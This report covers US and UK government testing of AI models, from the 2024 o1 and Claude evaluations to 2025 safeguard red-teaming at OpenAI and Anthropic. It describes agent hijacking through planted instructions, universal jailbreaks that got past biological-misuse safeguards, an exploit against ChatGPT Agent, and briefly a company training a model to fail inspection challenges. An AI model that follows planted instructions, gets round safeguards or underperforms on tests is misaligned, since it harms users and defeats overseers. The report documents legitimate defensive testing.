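The US institute also brought in specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and infrastructure, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence. They and the institute's own cyber experts read transcripts from o1 and the reference models. Each transcript recorded what an agent wrote, the commands it ran and the output it received. The institute asked for the reviewers' opinions on how difficult and realistic the Cybench challenges were, on each model's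 strengths and weaknesses, and on what these implied for the kinds of real hacking that worry the government.

Testers cannot answer these questions from a score. The first solve times in Cybench, for instance, are of little help in judging whether a real attacker would ever face the same problem. An experienced reader can also see whether an agent failed because it did not know what to do or because it mistyped a command at the last step, a distinction that mattered more than usual for o1. But US AISI and UK AISI did not publish the reviewers' opinions, the number of reviewers or how far they agreed. The review shows that a testing body can borrow specialists from security agencies at short notice. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed the institute's view of the model.

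In the British tests, o1 did slightly worse than the upgraded Claude, with a Pass@10 of 79% compared with 90% on tasks at the technical non-expert level. On finding and exploiting weaknesses, the main part of the test, o1 solved no tasks that the other models could not. It failed all ten attempts at a non-expert task that both versions of Claude had solved in one of ten attempts. The upgraded Claude also solved a practitioner-level task, though every model had failed at that level in the first exercise.

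The published figures for the apprentice level conflict. The findings at the start of the technical report's cyber part give o1 and the upgraded Claude 46% each. The detailed results later in the report give o1 36% of 13 tasks and Claude 46%, and the short summary by US AISI and UK AISI, last updated in February 2025, repeats the 36%. Six tasks out of 13 is 46%, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36%, which suggests that the tie is correct. But the same results also include a Pass@10 of 60% on three operating-system tasks, which is also impossible, so the mistake could be in the number of tasks. The two scores for o1 differ by about one task, and the two governments have left both online.

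### Biology

The US institute used the same 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench as before, but gave o1 a slightly larger set of DNA software tools for the sequence and cloning questions. o1 did about as well as human experts at reading tables and appeared weaker on protocols, figures, sequences and cloning. With the software, it came close to the experts on sequences, where the upgraded Claude had slightly beaten them in the first exercise. The UK institute again withheld its biology results.

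The institute tried two new methods. In one, it ran each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and scored the model's most frequent answer. Unlike Pass@20, this vote does not depend on the user recognising the right answer. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, the right option wins a vote of 20 about 70% of the time. o1 matched the experts on cloning by this method. The institute did not repeat the vote on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

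The other new method dealt with a weakness the institute had admitted in November, that a model can find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. Staff removed the options from five groups of 40 sequence questions, all of which had a single unambiguous answer. The model had to work out, for example, the length of a piece of copied DNA or the sizes of the fragments an enzyme would leave. Staff then read transcripts to check that the questions still worked without options.

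o1 and most of the other models generally did worse without options. The exception was counting how many fragments an enzyme would produce, where several models, including o1, did about equally well either way. The institute suggested that options offer little help there, because a model either finds the cutting sites or does not.

Part of the drop may come from strict marking. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379. A model that calculates 380 can pick 379 as the closest option on a multiple-choice question, but it gets no credit for 380 on a free-response one. The multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstated o1's ability to calculate exactly, but many of the free-response errors would make little practical difference in a laboratory. The institute remained uncertain how any of these scores translated into real-world risk.

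### Software and AI development

The US institute used the same nine machine-learning tasks as before but gave each model ten attempts at each task instead of five. An attempt could last up to 100 messages or two hours of tool time. o1 averaged 48% and the best reference model 49%, on the same scale as in the first exercise. o1's clearest success was in making a language model run faster, where it scored 41% and the next-best model 14%.

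The averages seem to cover only eight tasks. US AISI and UK AISI describe nine, but the results table has no row for predicting house prices, and the published averages match the means of the other eight. The report does not explain the omission.

The UK institute reused its families of agent tasks. o1 succeeded on 50% of the software engineering tasks, and the upgraded Claude succeeded on 67%. o1 scored 57% on general reasoning, close to o1-preview's 58%. Both o1 and Claude scored 2% on machine learning. The institute called these "fairly strong results" given the trouble with tools.

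o1 was better at research than at engineering. It had the highest scores on questions that require browsing the web, including 44% on the medium-difficulty set, compared with 29% for Claude. But it built a simple programming interface in only 80% of attempts, a task that the other three models in the comparison completed every time. Its worst result relative to the others was on a family of 1,000 tasks in which some of the tools are deliberately faulty and the agent has to notice. There o1 succeeded 24% of the time, while o1-preview and Claude both succeeded more than 70% of the time.

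o1 also gained more from repeated attempts. On British tasks that take an expert less than an hour, it was behind both o1-preview and the upgraded Claude on single attempts (55%, against 60% and 58%) but slightly ahead of both when any success in several attempts counted (84%, against 80% and 81%). The American machine-learning tasks show a similar pattern. Taking the best of ten attempts, o1 scored 81%, o1-preview 78% and Claude 73%. These leads are small, but a model that could do the work and sometimes spoiled an attempt by misusing a tool would produce this pattern. So would a model that was simply erratic. The UK institute could have told the two apart by reading the transcripts, but it did not inspect all of them for the shorter tasks, and it acknowledged that some attempts might have failed only because of formatting errors.

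### The two exercises compared

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Access problems | Limited testing period; a few faults in the test set-up | Limited testing period; model struggled with tools and formatting, so staff ran the full set twice |
| Outside experts named as helping with the tests | None | CISA and NSA for cyber; National Institutes of Health and Department of Homeland Security for biology |
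| Release to publication | 28 days (22 October to 19 November) | 13 days (5 to 18 December) |

All four outside agencies were American and assisted the US institute. The institutes do not describe what the biology specialists did.

The second report came out 13 days after o1's release, less than half the time the first report took, probably because the institutes could reuse much of the first one and had no safeguards results to write up. Until then, people deciding whether to use o1 had only OpenAI's account. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in one sentence of its system card and left out the results. Its advisory group rated o1 as medium risk overall and low risk for cybersecurity, while the institutes gave no rating.

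The institutes retested the older models in December, so the two reports also show how much a score can change when the model stays the same. The upgraded Claude rose from 36% to 46% on the British apprentice-level tasks, which now numbered 13 instead of 14. On the American machine-learning tasks it fell from 57% to 49%, and the June version of Claude fell by more than 15 points, to 30%. The US institute had changed the number of attempts, the time limits and apparently the set of tasks. If it had compared o1's 48% in December with the upgraded Claude's 57% in November, o1 would have looked clearly weaker, but under the same conditions the two were almost level. An inspectorate that wanted to track models over several years would have to keep older ones available and retest them whenever it changed its methods.

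## Why the two governments' results differed, and attempts to make tests agree

The American and British hacking tests ranked the new model differently in both exercises. On the American tests, the upgraded Claude scored slightly below two older models, and o1 came first. On the British tests, the upgraded Claude beat the older models and did slightly better than o1. The disagreement came partly from chance and partly from the choice of tasks. In the same months, an international network of testing institutes began to study the problem by having three governments run identical tests on one model.

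### What the institutes had in common

US AISI and UK AISI ran their agents in the same basic loop, usually inside a Docker container, a sealed software environment that testers can recreate exactly. Both gave models several attempts at most tasks and published standard errors with their scores. They generally set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is (at 0, it always produces the most likely continuation), to 1 because that had worked best in simple trials.

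The two governments' tests shared little else, and had no hacking or software tasks in common. The American solve times can't be converted into the British difficulty ratings. The American scale is itself inconsistent, because the four competitions behind Cybench had teams of different sizes, and for one of them the recorded time covers only the eight best teams. The two governments' graders used different criteria in the safeguards tests, and the reference models varied from test to test.

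### Two rankings of the same models

In each test, the upgraded Claude finished only one task ahead of or behind the model it was compared with. It solved 13 of the 40 Cybench challenges, one fewer than the best reference model, and five of the 14 British apprentice-level tasks, one more than the June version of Claude.

One possible explanation is that the US institute included OpenAI's o1-preview among its reference models, while the UK institute left it out of its hacking comparison. But even without o1-preview, the American ranking would have put the June version of Claude ahead of the newer one. The June version's average success rate of 25.3% on Cybench corresponds to 101 successes in 400 attempts. The twelve challenges that all four models solved account for 97 of these. The other four came on two more challenges, three on one and one on the other, so the June version also solved 14.

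Chance is a better explanation. If a model solves a share p of N tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / (N − 1)).

The standard error is about 7.5 percentage points for 13 of 40 and 13 points for five of 14. The gaps between the models were only 2.5 and 7 points. The June version had also solved its fourteenth challenge in one attempt out of ten. If its real chance on each attempt was 10%, it would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time (0.9^10). When the US institute tested both versions again in December, the order reversed. US AISI and UK AISI report that the upgraded Claude solved 14 challenges and the June version solved 13.

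The disagreement over o1 is harder to explain by chance. The UK institute included o1-preview this time, and the gap on the American tests was wider, with o1 solving 18 challenges and the upgraded Claude 14. Both models attempted the same challenges, so comparing their error bars understates the evidence. o1 solved every challenge that Claude solved, plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four would be a coin toss, and o1 would win them all one time in 16. That is suggestive, but it falls short of the one in 20 that researchers usually require.

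Cryptography is the likely reason for the different rankings. o1 may have been better at it than Claude and about level elsewhere. Cryptography accounts for 15 of the 40 Cybench challenges, including all three that only o1 solved. On the other 25, o1 solved 12, at most one more than the upgraded Claude. That resembles the British result, in which o1 solved no task in finding or exploiting weaknesses that the other models could not. The UK institute had a few cryptographic tasks, but it sorted its tasks by other skills, so a strength in cryptography would not have stood out. This explanation fits both governments' results, but it needs a fresh test, because it is easy to find an explanation by removing a category after seeing the scores.

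### A treaty limit of 40%

Suppose a treaty banned the release of any model able to solve more than 40% of professional hacking challenges within ten attempts. Inspectors test o1 on Cybench, and it solves 18 of the 40 challenges, or 45%. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about eight percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from roughly 29% to 61%. The model could therefore be well over the limit or well under it.

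The inspectors could quite easily make a wrong accusation. A model that can solve exactly 40% of such challenges complies with the treaty, but it would solve 18 or more of a random set of 40 about 31% of the time. To keep that risk below 5%, the inspectors would have to require a score of at least 22 out of 40 (55%) before making an accusation. They would then miss many real breaches, because a model that can solve half of all such challenges would score below 22 about two times in three.

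Using more challenges would reduce the uncertainty. If a model scored 45%, the inspectors would need about 270 challenges to say with 95% confidence that it was over the limit, nearly seven times as many as the 40 in Cybench. More attempts at the same 40 would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from which challenges are in the set.

The treaty could avoid this problem by defining the limit as a score on 40 named challenges. The inspectors would no longer have to estimate how the model would do on others, and 17 successes would be a breach. Luck would still matter a little. o1 solved two of its 18 challenges in only one attempt out of ten. If its real chance of solving each was 10% per attempt, it would fail both in a second inspection about 12% of the time and score 16 out of 40, exactly at the limit. A bigger drawback is that a company that knew the challenges could train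 its model to fail them, or keep their solutions out of its training data.

The number of attempts allowed also affects whether a model appears to comply. On single attempts, o1 averaged 34.5%, so under a treaty with a 40% limit it would comply if the test allowed one attempt and appear to break the limit if it allowed ten. The two governments also published two figures for o1 on the British apprentice-level tasks, 36% and 46%, which fall on either side of that limit.

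### One group of tasks in two categories

The UK institute averaged its software and reasoning tests by category, but it was inconsistent how one family of tasks was categorized: "Bugged Tools", in which the tools are deliberately faulty. For the Claude test, US AISI and UK AISI list it under general reasoning in the methods but under software engineering in the results. For the o1 test, they list it under general reasoning, but the published averages are correct only if it counts as software engineering.

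Every family has equal weight in the averages. The upgraded Claude scored 72%, 90%, 76%, 95%, 44% and 20% on the six software families in the first exercise, an average of 66%. Without the 72% for Bugged Tools, the average is 65%. The table gives the same calculation for the other models, using the published score for each family.

| Exercise | Model | Software with Bugged Tools | Software without it | General reasoning without Bugged Tools | General reasoning with it |
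|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Upgraded Claude | 66% | 65% | 47% | 51% |
| Claude | June Claude | 64% | 64% | 29% | 33% |
| Claude | GPT-4o | 48% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| o1 | o1 | 50% | 54% | 57% | 54% |
| o1 | Upgraded Claude | 67% | 66% | 50% | 52% |
| o1 | o1-preview | 58% | 56% | 58% | 59% |

Moving Bugged Tools to general reasoning makes little difference in the first exercise, although the upgraded Claude's lead over the June version in software shrinks from 2.5 points to less than one. It matters much more in the second, because o1 did so badly on those tasks. In software, o1's deficit to Claude falls from 17 points to 12. In general reasoning, its lead over Claude falls from nearly eight points to between one and two, and its near-tie with o1-preview becomes a deficit of almost six. Either category is defensible, so two institutes could sort these tasks differently and publish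 noticeably different accounts of o1 from the same data.

### The network's first pilot

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, the day after the Claude results came out. In October and November, its American, British and Singaporean members had tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with advice from the others. Anyone can download this model, so the testers did not need a company to give them access. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this pilot test.

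The members chose three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, and MMMLU covers 14 languages. The first two were probably too easy to distinguish good models, but the members wanted to learn about the testing process. Their technical experts met every week. Each team recorded its settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, so the others could compare them. The network also used two testing platforms, the British Inspect and Moonshot, the open-source toolkit that Singapore uses, to see how well the platforms could work together.

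On the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore got 89.9% and the US got 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Either can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. After the fixes, Singapore's score was 96.2%, close to the American one, and the British score was 94.8%.

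On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions to see how much these mattered. They scored answers with the F1 measure, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision is the share of the model's answer that is correct, and recall is the share of the correct answer that the model gave. If the correct answer has two words and the model gives both plus two others, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is about 67%.

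| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The American team had spent extra time adjusting its prompts to this benchmark. Its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's, almost 19 times the standard error of the difference. With a treaty limit of 80, the same model would have exceeded the limit in the American test but not in the British one. Standard errors estimate how a score would change with different tasks, so they don't cover differences between testers. US AISI and UK AISI likewise note that their error bars for o1 leave out the effect of a different agent design. The eight-point error in the treaty example is therefore too small if inspectors can design their own agents.

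Only the US institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute wrote all its worked examples in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages. In the discussion that followed, members suggested working with native speakers and writing examples in each language.

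According to the pilot's recommendations, testers should settle their methods before the test, for example by registering them, and agree on how to report negative results. They should also document every setting. Because a score depends on how much effort went into the prompts, they can report scores from several levels of effort instead of a single number.

### Safety tests in ten languages

The network's second exercise dealt with testing models in different languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as the exercise's leaders. A full report followed in June 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from nine members, including Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Union, but not the United States.

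The members tested whether two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled harmful requests equally well in ten languages. The full test set had 699 prompts per language, but the members translated only part of it for some languages. The prompts covered violations of privacy and intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and staff elsewhere read the answers in languages they knew. A third model also graded every answer, so the members could compare its grades with human ones.

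Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, although every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest on intellectual property. In some languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, a model would begin with a warning but then give part of the harmful instructions. Such answers are hard to grade as either safe or unsafe.

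As a check on the testers, Japan and Australia independently repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese ones twice, and found the results consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis. The human graders were less consistent. Vij and colleagues report that some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few people to check each other's work. The members concluded that a model could do a first round of grading but that people still had to review it, especially where the harm was subtle.

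### Agents, settings and faulty tasks

The third exercise tested AI agents. The network published the results on 17 July 2025, for a meeting in Vancouver, and has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) again names the UK, Singapore and Japan as leaders of the exercise. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, call it the largest test the members had run together. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. The United States is again not listed as a participant, but the hacking testers used the version of Cybench that the US institute had written and made public.

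According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), three members ran the hacking tests: the Commission's AI Office, the UK institute and Australia. They first ran the same baseline test to check that their set-ups matched. They gave two openly released models, labelled E and F, ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench challenges and at each of 79 tasks from Intercode, an easier set. Each member then changed particular settings one at a time, keeping the rest constant.

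The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, and Model F in about 57% and 8%. Most of the other changes had no clear effect:

- **Length:** Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no new successes. Model E used up the lower limit in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly because it kept repeating itself.
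- **Tools:** Taking away the Python tool or the command-line tools lowered scores only slightly. The agents found ways round it, such as starting Python from the command line, though they used far more text.
- **Attempts:** Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
- **Temperature:** Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. In their closing advice, Seah and colleagues have the two models the wrong way round.

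Changes to the prompt had no significant effect either, which seems to contradict the pilot. However, the testers tried only two alternative prompts, and the error ranges were wide. On Intercode, Model E's score fell by up to 5.5 points and Model F's by up to 5.7. These drops are about as large as some of the gaps that worried the three institutes in 2024, so the exercise gives little reason to think testers can ignore prompts.

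Some of the tasks were faulty. In one, the prompt gave the name of the file to use as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, neither agent ever succeeded, and at least one attempt failed because the agent could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. The testers searched the Intercode logs for phrases such as "Timeout" and found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Most of these tasks were probably still solvable by another route, so the percentages do not measure how many failures the environment caused, but the problems could easily have affected a ranking of the two models.

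For fraud and leaks, the members wrote or adapted 156 tasks and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests in which the agent came across a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. Still others were vague requests that an agent could easily carry out in an unsafe way. The larger of the two models passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller passed 14% to 35%. These rates were much lower than in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

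The two grading models often disagreed with human graders. The better model's verdict differed from the human one in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other model's in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. When an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people tended to fail it for partly complying, while some grading models passed it because it had not finished the task. People also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether it is acceptable to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some human graders gave every task a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to judge.

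The Canadian team's work on Farsi shows that a model can score better on safety because it lacks the skill to finish harmful tasks. On tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model scored eight points better in Farsi than in English. The team read the transcripts and found that agents often started on harmful tasks in Farsi but could not operate the translated tools well enough to finish. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

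### Identical tests and different tests

Comparing results from identical tests is a good way to find mistakes in how an institute runs a test. Singapore's mathematics score was plausible by itself, and the teams looked for a fault only because it differed from one it should have matched. The US and UK had no such check in their hacking tests of Claude and o1, because they had no hacking tasks in common. The UK institute had to discover from its own logs that its Python tool was timing out during the Claude test, and the American results would not have revealed the problem if it had missed it.

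Identical tests are much worse than separate ones at revealing mistakes in the tasks. Every institute that ran the task with the wrong file name would have seen agents fail for the same reason, and their agreement would have made the result look more reliable than it was. Agreement would be just as misleading if the answers to a public benchmark had leaked into a model's training data. Separate tests offer some protection against both problems, and they measure a wider range of abilities. Together, the American and British tests suggested that o1 was strong in cryptography and poor at noticing faulty tools, and neither set alone would have shown both.

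The third exercise combined the two approaches by starting with a common baseline and then dividing up the variations. The US and UK could have done something similar in 2024 without using any of their limited time with the new models. Before the tests began, both institutes could have run the same small set of tasks on an already public model, such as GPT-4o, and compared the results task by task. If one institute's agent solved a task in all ten attempts and the other's never did, the cause would almost certainly be a difference in set-up, which staff could have fixed before the new model arrived.

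## 2025: joint testing of safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025 the two institutes, which both changed their names that year, stopped producing a joint report for each new model and began working with OpenAI and Anthropic for months at a time. Their staff looked for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards and products, the companies made fixes, and the staff tested again. Most public information about this work comes from the companies.

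### Attacks on agents, January 2025

The institutes took an early step in this direction with a model they already knew. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post of 17 January 2025, is about agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had then been on sale for three months. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that it carries out the attacker's task. The US institute measured how often this worked in AgentDojo, a public test with four simulated settings, including an office and a bank.

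The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded against the model 11% of the time. Red teamers from both institutes then developed new attacks for this model using one group of office tasks, and tested them on another group that they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so anyone who had relied on the 11% figure would have badly overrated the model's defences.

The US institute also repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each. This raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others succeeded easily.

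### The US institute and ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It can browse the web, run code and act on websites where the user has logged in, so a security flaw could do much more harm than in an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), a company post of 12 September, describes how staff at the US institute used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version.

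They found two new vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The institute's staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more analysis they built an exploit that worked about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

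CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the mistaken first judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to the institute. If OpenAI is right, a team that had to finish in a few days might well have dismissed two serious flaws as harmless. OpenAI credits the discovery to the team's combined skills in conventional cybersecurity and in attacking AI agents. The testers also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

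This test examined whether an outsider could turn a product against its own user, whereas the 2024 hacking tests had measured whether a model could attack other people's systems. OpenAI repaired the product as a result, and a score would have been of little use to the company after that.

### The UK institute and biological misuse

The UK institute had started work in May on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI could not rule out that ChatGPT Agent would help a novice cause severe biological harm, so as a precaution it treated the product as capable of doing so. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of protection. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked whether an answer was safe to show. Automated systems and human reviewers could also identify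 and ban users.

The British testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. They began on o3, an older OpenAI model, with an earlier version of the protections. The testers reported an attack, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and the testing started again. By the time ChatGPT Agent came out, the testers had completed four rounds and found seven universal attacks, all of which also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the updated system back for more testing.

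Starting on an older model eased the time pressure that testers had faced in 2024. OpenAI's safeguards changed less between products than its models did, so the British team could do much of its work before the new product was ready. For example, GPT-5, released in August, used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT Agent.

The two companies' technical staff and the testers could also discuss problems as they arose. OpenAI and the UK institute met about once a week from May to August, and OpenAI used earlier findings to build special configurations for the next tests. By September the institute had supplied more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's software, and others led it to fix how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it uncovered places where harmful material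 could enter or leave without the moderation system checking it.

The testers got through again after the repairs. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5 system card that the UK institute found several ways past the model's refusals. The monitor flagged the output in most cases, but one attack evaded every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. The company argues that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. According to OpenAI, the UK institute considered the full system substantially stronger by the end of the summer.

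The argument about bans is convincing when an attacker has to invent an attack, since the British testers had inside information and OpenAI had switched off its banning system for them. It is weaker when an attacker copies a finished attack and needs only a few attempts. OpenAI has other measures for that case, including rewards for reporting jailbreaks and a team that looks for jailbreaks on social media.

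FAR.AI, a private group, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent and found less than the UK institute did. It found three partial vulnerabilities, none of which got past all the defences. The two tests are only loosely comparable, because the teams tested different versions and the UK institute had much more time. Still, the results suggest that failing to find a universal attack in a week or two of testing is poor evidence that none exists.

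### Both institutes and Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) on the same day as OpenAI's account. It covers about a year of work, which began with consultations and grew into continuing tests at different stages of development. Both institutes examined the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before their release.

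Anthropic says that each institute tested "several iterations" of the classifiers but does not say how many rounds there were. The testers could work with early versions, develop an attack on a model without any protection, and then see how well it worked as Anthropic added safeguards. They could also watch the classifiers' scores as they worked, which let them tell whether a change in approach had brought an attack closer to success, when otherwise a failed request would have shown only that something had blocked it.

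The company also shared the design of its safeguards, reports on known weaknesses and detailed content rules, including specific requests that the model should refuse. During critical phases, the teams were in touch every day. The testers found vulnerabilities both before and after release, and Anthropic made several kinds of change:

- It patched weaknesses in early classifiers.
- It redesigned the structure of its safeguards after the testers found a universal jailbreak, because a patch for that one attack would have left similar attacks open.
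- It improved how its filters detect disguised harmful material.
- It was still using a more recent universal jailbreak, which the testers had found with an automated system, to improve its defences in September.

Anthropic also took advice on what evidence its risk assessments needed, how to monitor models after release and how to respond quickly to new attacks. It attributes all the findings to "government red-teamers" or to both institutes together, so readers cannot tell which government found the flaw that led to the redesign.

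### Access in 2024 and 2025

The companies gave the testers much more than they are known to have given them in the joint tests of 2024.

| | Joint tests, late 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without safeguards | US institute had a helpful-only Claude, with grading its only reported use; early o1 lacked some planned protections | UK institute had helpful-only versions | Both institutes had versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
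| Prototypes of safeguards | None reported | Both institutes for ChatGPT Agent; UK institute also for GPT-5 | Both institutes |
| Internal policy | None reported | UK institute saw guidance on biological misuse | Both institutes saw detailed content rules |
| Safety monitors | None reported | UK institute could read the monitors' reasoning | Both institutes could see classifier scores |
| Period | At most 12 days before release for Claude, if testers received it on the date of the version they tested | May to August for the main British work | About a year |

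CyberScoop reported that the companies had also provided training data, but neither company mentions this in its account. Still, the UK institute had much more than the prompt-only access that the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised in 2024. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post about the two companies' accounts, calls this in-depth access "necessary" for the institute's work.

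Deeper access also tied the testers more closely to the companies. OpenAI supplied the biological questions for the safeguard tests before ChatGPT Agent's release, and its policies defined what counted as misuse. That is sensible when the aim is to help a company enforce its rules, but an outsider would need other questions to judge whether the rules were strict enough. The testers also influenced the design of the safeguards, which makes them less independent judges of the finished product.

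### Joint and parallel work

At OpenAI, the US and UK institutes mostly worked in parallel. The US institute attacked ChatGPT Agent as a product, while the UK institute concentrated on biological safeguards. Both had access to prototypes for safeguard testing before ChatGPT Agent's release, but OpenAI's detailed account of the attacks and repairs is about the UK team. Both institutes also tested GPT-5's hacking, biological and chemical abilities, as well as its safeguards. The US institute did this work under a newly signed agreement. OpenAI does not say that the institutes shared tasks or produced a common result.

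At Anthropic, both institutes tested the same defence system, but each had its own agreement with the company. It is unclear from the public accounts whether they planned attacks together, as they did in January, or simply sent their findings to the same engineers.

The US government nevertheless presented all of it as shared work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a statement of 25 September, credits the American institute's research with improving security at both companies and describes that research as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". That description is plausible for the overall relationship but hard to apply to the ChatGPT Agent exploit, because OpenAI's account of that work names only the American team.

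### The September 2025 statement

NIST also says in its statement that the institutes "continue to work towards promoting secure AI innovation". Its two examples are best practices for measuring AI models and setting standards for them, and a better understanding of what the most advanced models can do.

This wording comes almost unchanged from the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, which the two governments had signed a week earlier, on 18 September. The memorandum set up the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broad plan for cooperation on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The memorandum also lists "exchanging talent" among the institutes' tasks, which NIST left out. In April 2024 the governments had said they would explore staff exchanges, so the new text was slightly firmer on this point.

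In other respects, the new memorandum promised less than the one from 2024. It contained no plan for a joint test and did not cover access to unreleased models or sharing what companies disclose. It created no legal obligations and committed no money. It was to take effect alongside progress on a separate economic deal between the two countries, and either government could end it with notice, by default 180 days. It was not meant to change existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum presumably still applied.

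The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes. NIST's statement reflects the new focus, presenting the work as a way to protect American companies and innovation from security threats. CyberScoop noted that some experts feared both governments were giving safety a lower priority, and that both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names. Yet testers were still looking for ways to get dangerous biological help from a model. NIST's statement is good evidence that the cooperation had survived a change of American government, but it gave Britain no firm claim to future access.

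### Joint reports since o1

The institutes have published no joint technical report on an unreleased model since the one on o1 in December 2024. The posts listed on UK AISI's website through late October 2026 include only one later joint evaluation of a particular model. It is a short, preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published it on 23 July, a week after the model's release.

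That assessment covers only hacking. On 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

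The two governments reported a single set of results for Kimi K3 under both names, whereas in 2024 they printed separate results for Claude and o1 side by side. In that sense the Kimi K3 assessment was more fully joint. It was also easier to arrange, since the model was already public. CAISI, the US institute, had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, without a joint report, according to its own publication.

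CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises a paper that the institutes also wrote together, with the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true. The paper compares many models and does not replace a full report on any one of them.

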